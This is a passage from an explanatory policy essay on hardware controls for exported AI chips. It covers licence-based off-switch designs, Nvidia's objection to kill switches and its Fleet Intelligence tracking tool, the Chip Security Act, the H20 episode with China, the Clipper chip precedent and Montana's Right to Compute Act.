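Petrie would also require several independent parties to approve any use of the key. But his rough figures imply that a million chips would need about two billion licences a day, so computers would have to issue them automatically. An intruder who controlled those computers might be able to issue licences without stealing the key.

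If the private key leaked, nobody could replace the public key fixed in chips already sold. Owners of MSI computers faced the same problem. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches so that a leak would affect fewer chips.

To guard against network failures, he suggests licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device. That helps only while the chips stay on, because in the main design every block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers up, and a used licence won't match the new nonce. A hospital that lost power and its internet connection in the same storm couldn't restart its AI chips until someone brought new licences.

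### Nvidia's objection and its own tracking tool

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It noted that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use its chips, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

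This is a strong argument against an off-switch, and the attacks Petrie lists support it. Petrie published his design, and owners would know that their chips needed licences, so it isn't fair to call it a secret backdoor. But even a published off-switch could stop an owner's computers against the owner's wishes.

The argument is weaker against location checks, which don't need to be able to stop a chip from working. Nvidia itself accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user". But an optional check won't catch many smugglers, because they can turn it off, so a government that wants to rely on location checks has to make them mandatory.

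On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that collects data from the server without changing anything and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delays to help estimate where chips are.

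An owner can read the program's code, and nothing in these descriptions suggests that the program can switch a chip off. But it is no longer optional for these customers, so it doesn't fully meet the standard Nvidia set in 2025. It is also unclear how strict the rule will be. Voltgrid News says Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company hasn't disclosed any penalties.

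The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking can't work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that "of course" they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

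### What the Chip Security Act would require

A June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would give the US Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism must help show whether someone has diverted a chip to a country such as China. It could be a timed signal, but also a regular inspection or a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. A data centre with no internet connection could therefore comply.

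If a check fails, the Commerce Department may require a report after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The bill doesn't require the chip to stop working, so Nvidia's warning about kill switches doesn't describe it, and the bill's supporters are right on this point.

The bill doesn't ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" them. The text says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The text also preserves Commerce's other export-control powers and lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study.

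O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments could combine location checks with a way to deactivate chips in prohibited countries. A court might have to decide whether the Commerce Department could order that under the bill.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. But Huizenga's bill would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs to do so. That record would be valuable to foreign spies. The bill does tell Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when designing the enhanced mechanisms, and to study whether they would create new vulnerabilities.

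Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill requires inspections to be "periodic" but not random, so a smuggler might be able to move chips before the inspectors arrive. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for only about ten more full-time staff.

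ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one or released the final text.

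### China and the H20

In July 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one and published its article on kill switches a few days later. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

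This episode suggests that a proposal to track chips can damage trust before anyone builds the mechanism. A customer can't easily prove that a chip contains nothing hidden, so it has to decide whether to trust the manufacturer and the government that regulates it. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise doubts even if it didn't believe them. The episode is therefore better evidence that a rival can benefit from raising such suspicions than that customers elsewhere share them.

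Publishing how a check works should help reassure customers in friendly countries. It will probably do less to reassure a government that sees any American control over its computers as a threat.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy of it. During a call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could get both halves, recover the key for the call and listen in.

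Anyone who stole the agencies' copies might have been able to listen in too. The government also kept the encryption method secret, so most outside experts couldn't check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the extra block of data. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A caller could find a fake block that passed in under an hour on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police couldn't decrypt.

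NVIDIA says researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. Blaze's attack let users tamper with it to escape surveillance, not to spy on other people. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks differ from Clipper because they need no new hardware, can't read anyone's data and would work openly. The point about data is the most convincing. A location check doesn't need a copy of any key that protects a customer's data, so it avoids Clipper's most serious danger. The lack of new hardware is less reassuring, because badly designed software can also let intruders in, as Sony BMG's did. Openness isn't guaranteed either, because the bill doesn't require companies to publish their code.

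Blaze's discovery is still relevant because people will look for ways around restrictions that target them. A smuggler with an extracted signing key could fake a chip's location, much as Blaze faked Clipper's extra block. Foreign customers could also refuse to buy tracked chips, though replacing Nvidia's best chips might be harder for them than doing without Clipper was for callers in the 1990s.

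An off-switch has more in common with Clipper, because an outside authority would hold a key that affects many people's machines. The main danger of an off-switch is that a mistake, an attack or a political decision would stop computers that people depend on, whereas the main danger of Clipper was that someone would listen to private calls.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered laws that make it harder for governments to restrict computers. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, covers hardware, software and AI. Any state or local government restriction on people's ability to own or use these for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The law's examples include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

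Montana would therefore need very good reasons to order its residents to use chips with an off-switch. But the law limits only governments, so it doesn't stop Nvidia from building a restriction into its chips or give owners a right to remove one. It also can't override federal law. For now it conflicts little with the Chip Security Act, because the June text of that act doesn't apply to chips in the United States.

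The Montana law also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a power company ran such a system on chips with an off-switch, a sensible policy would cover what to do when the licences stop arriving.
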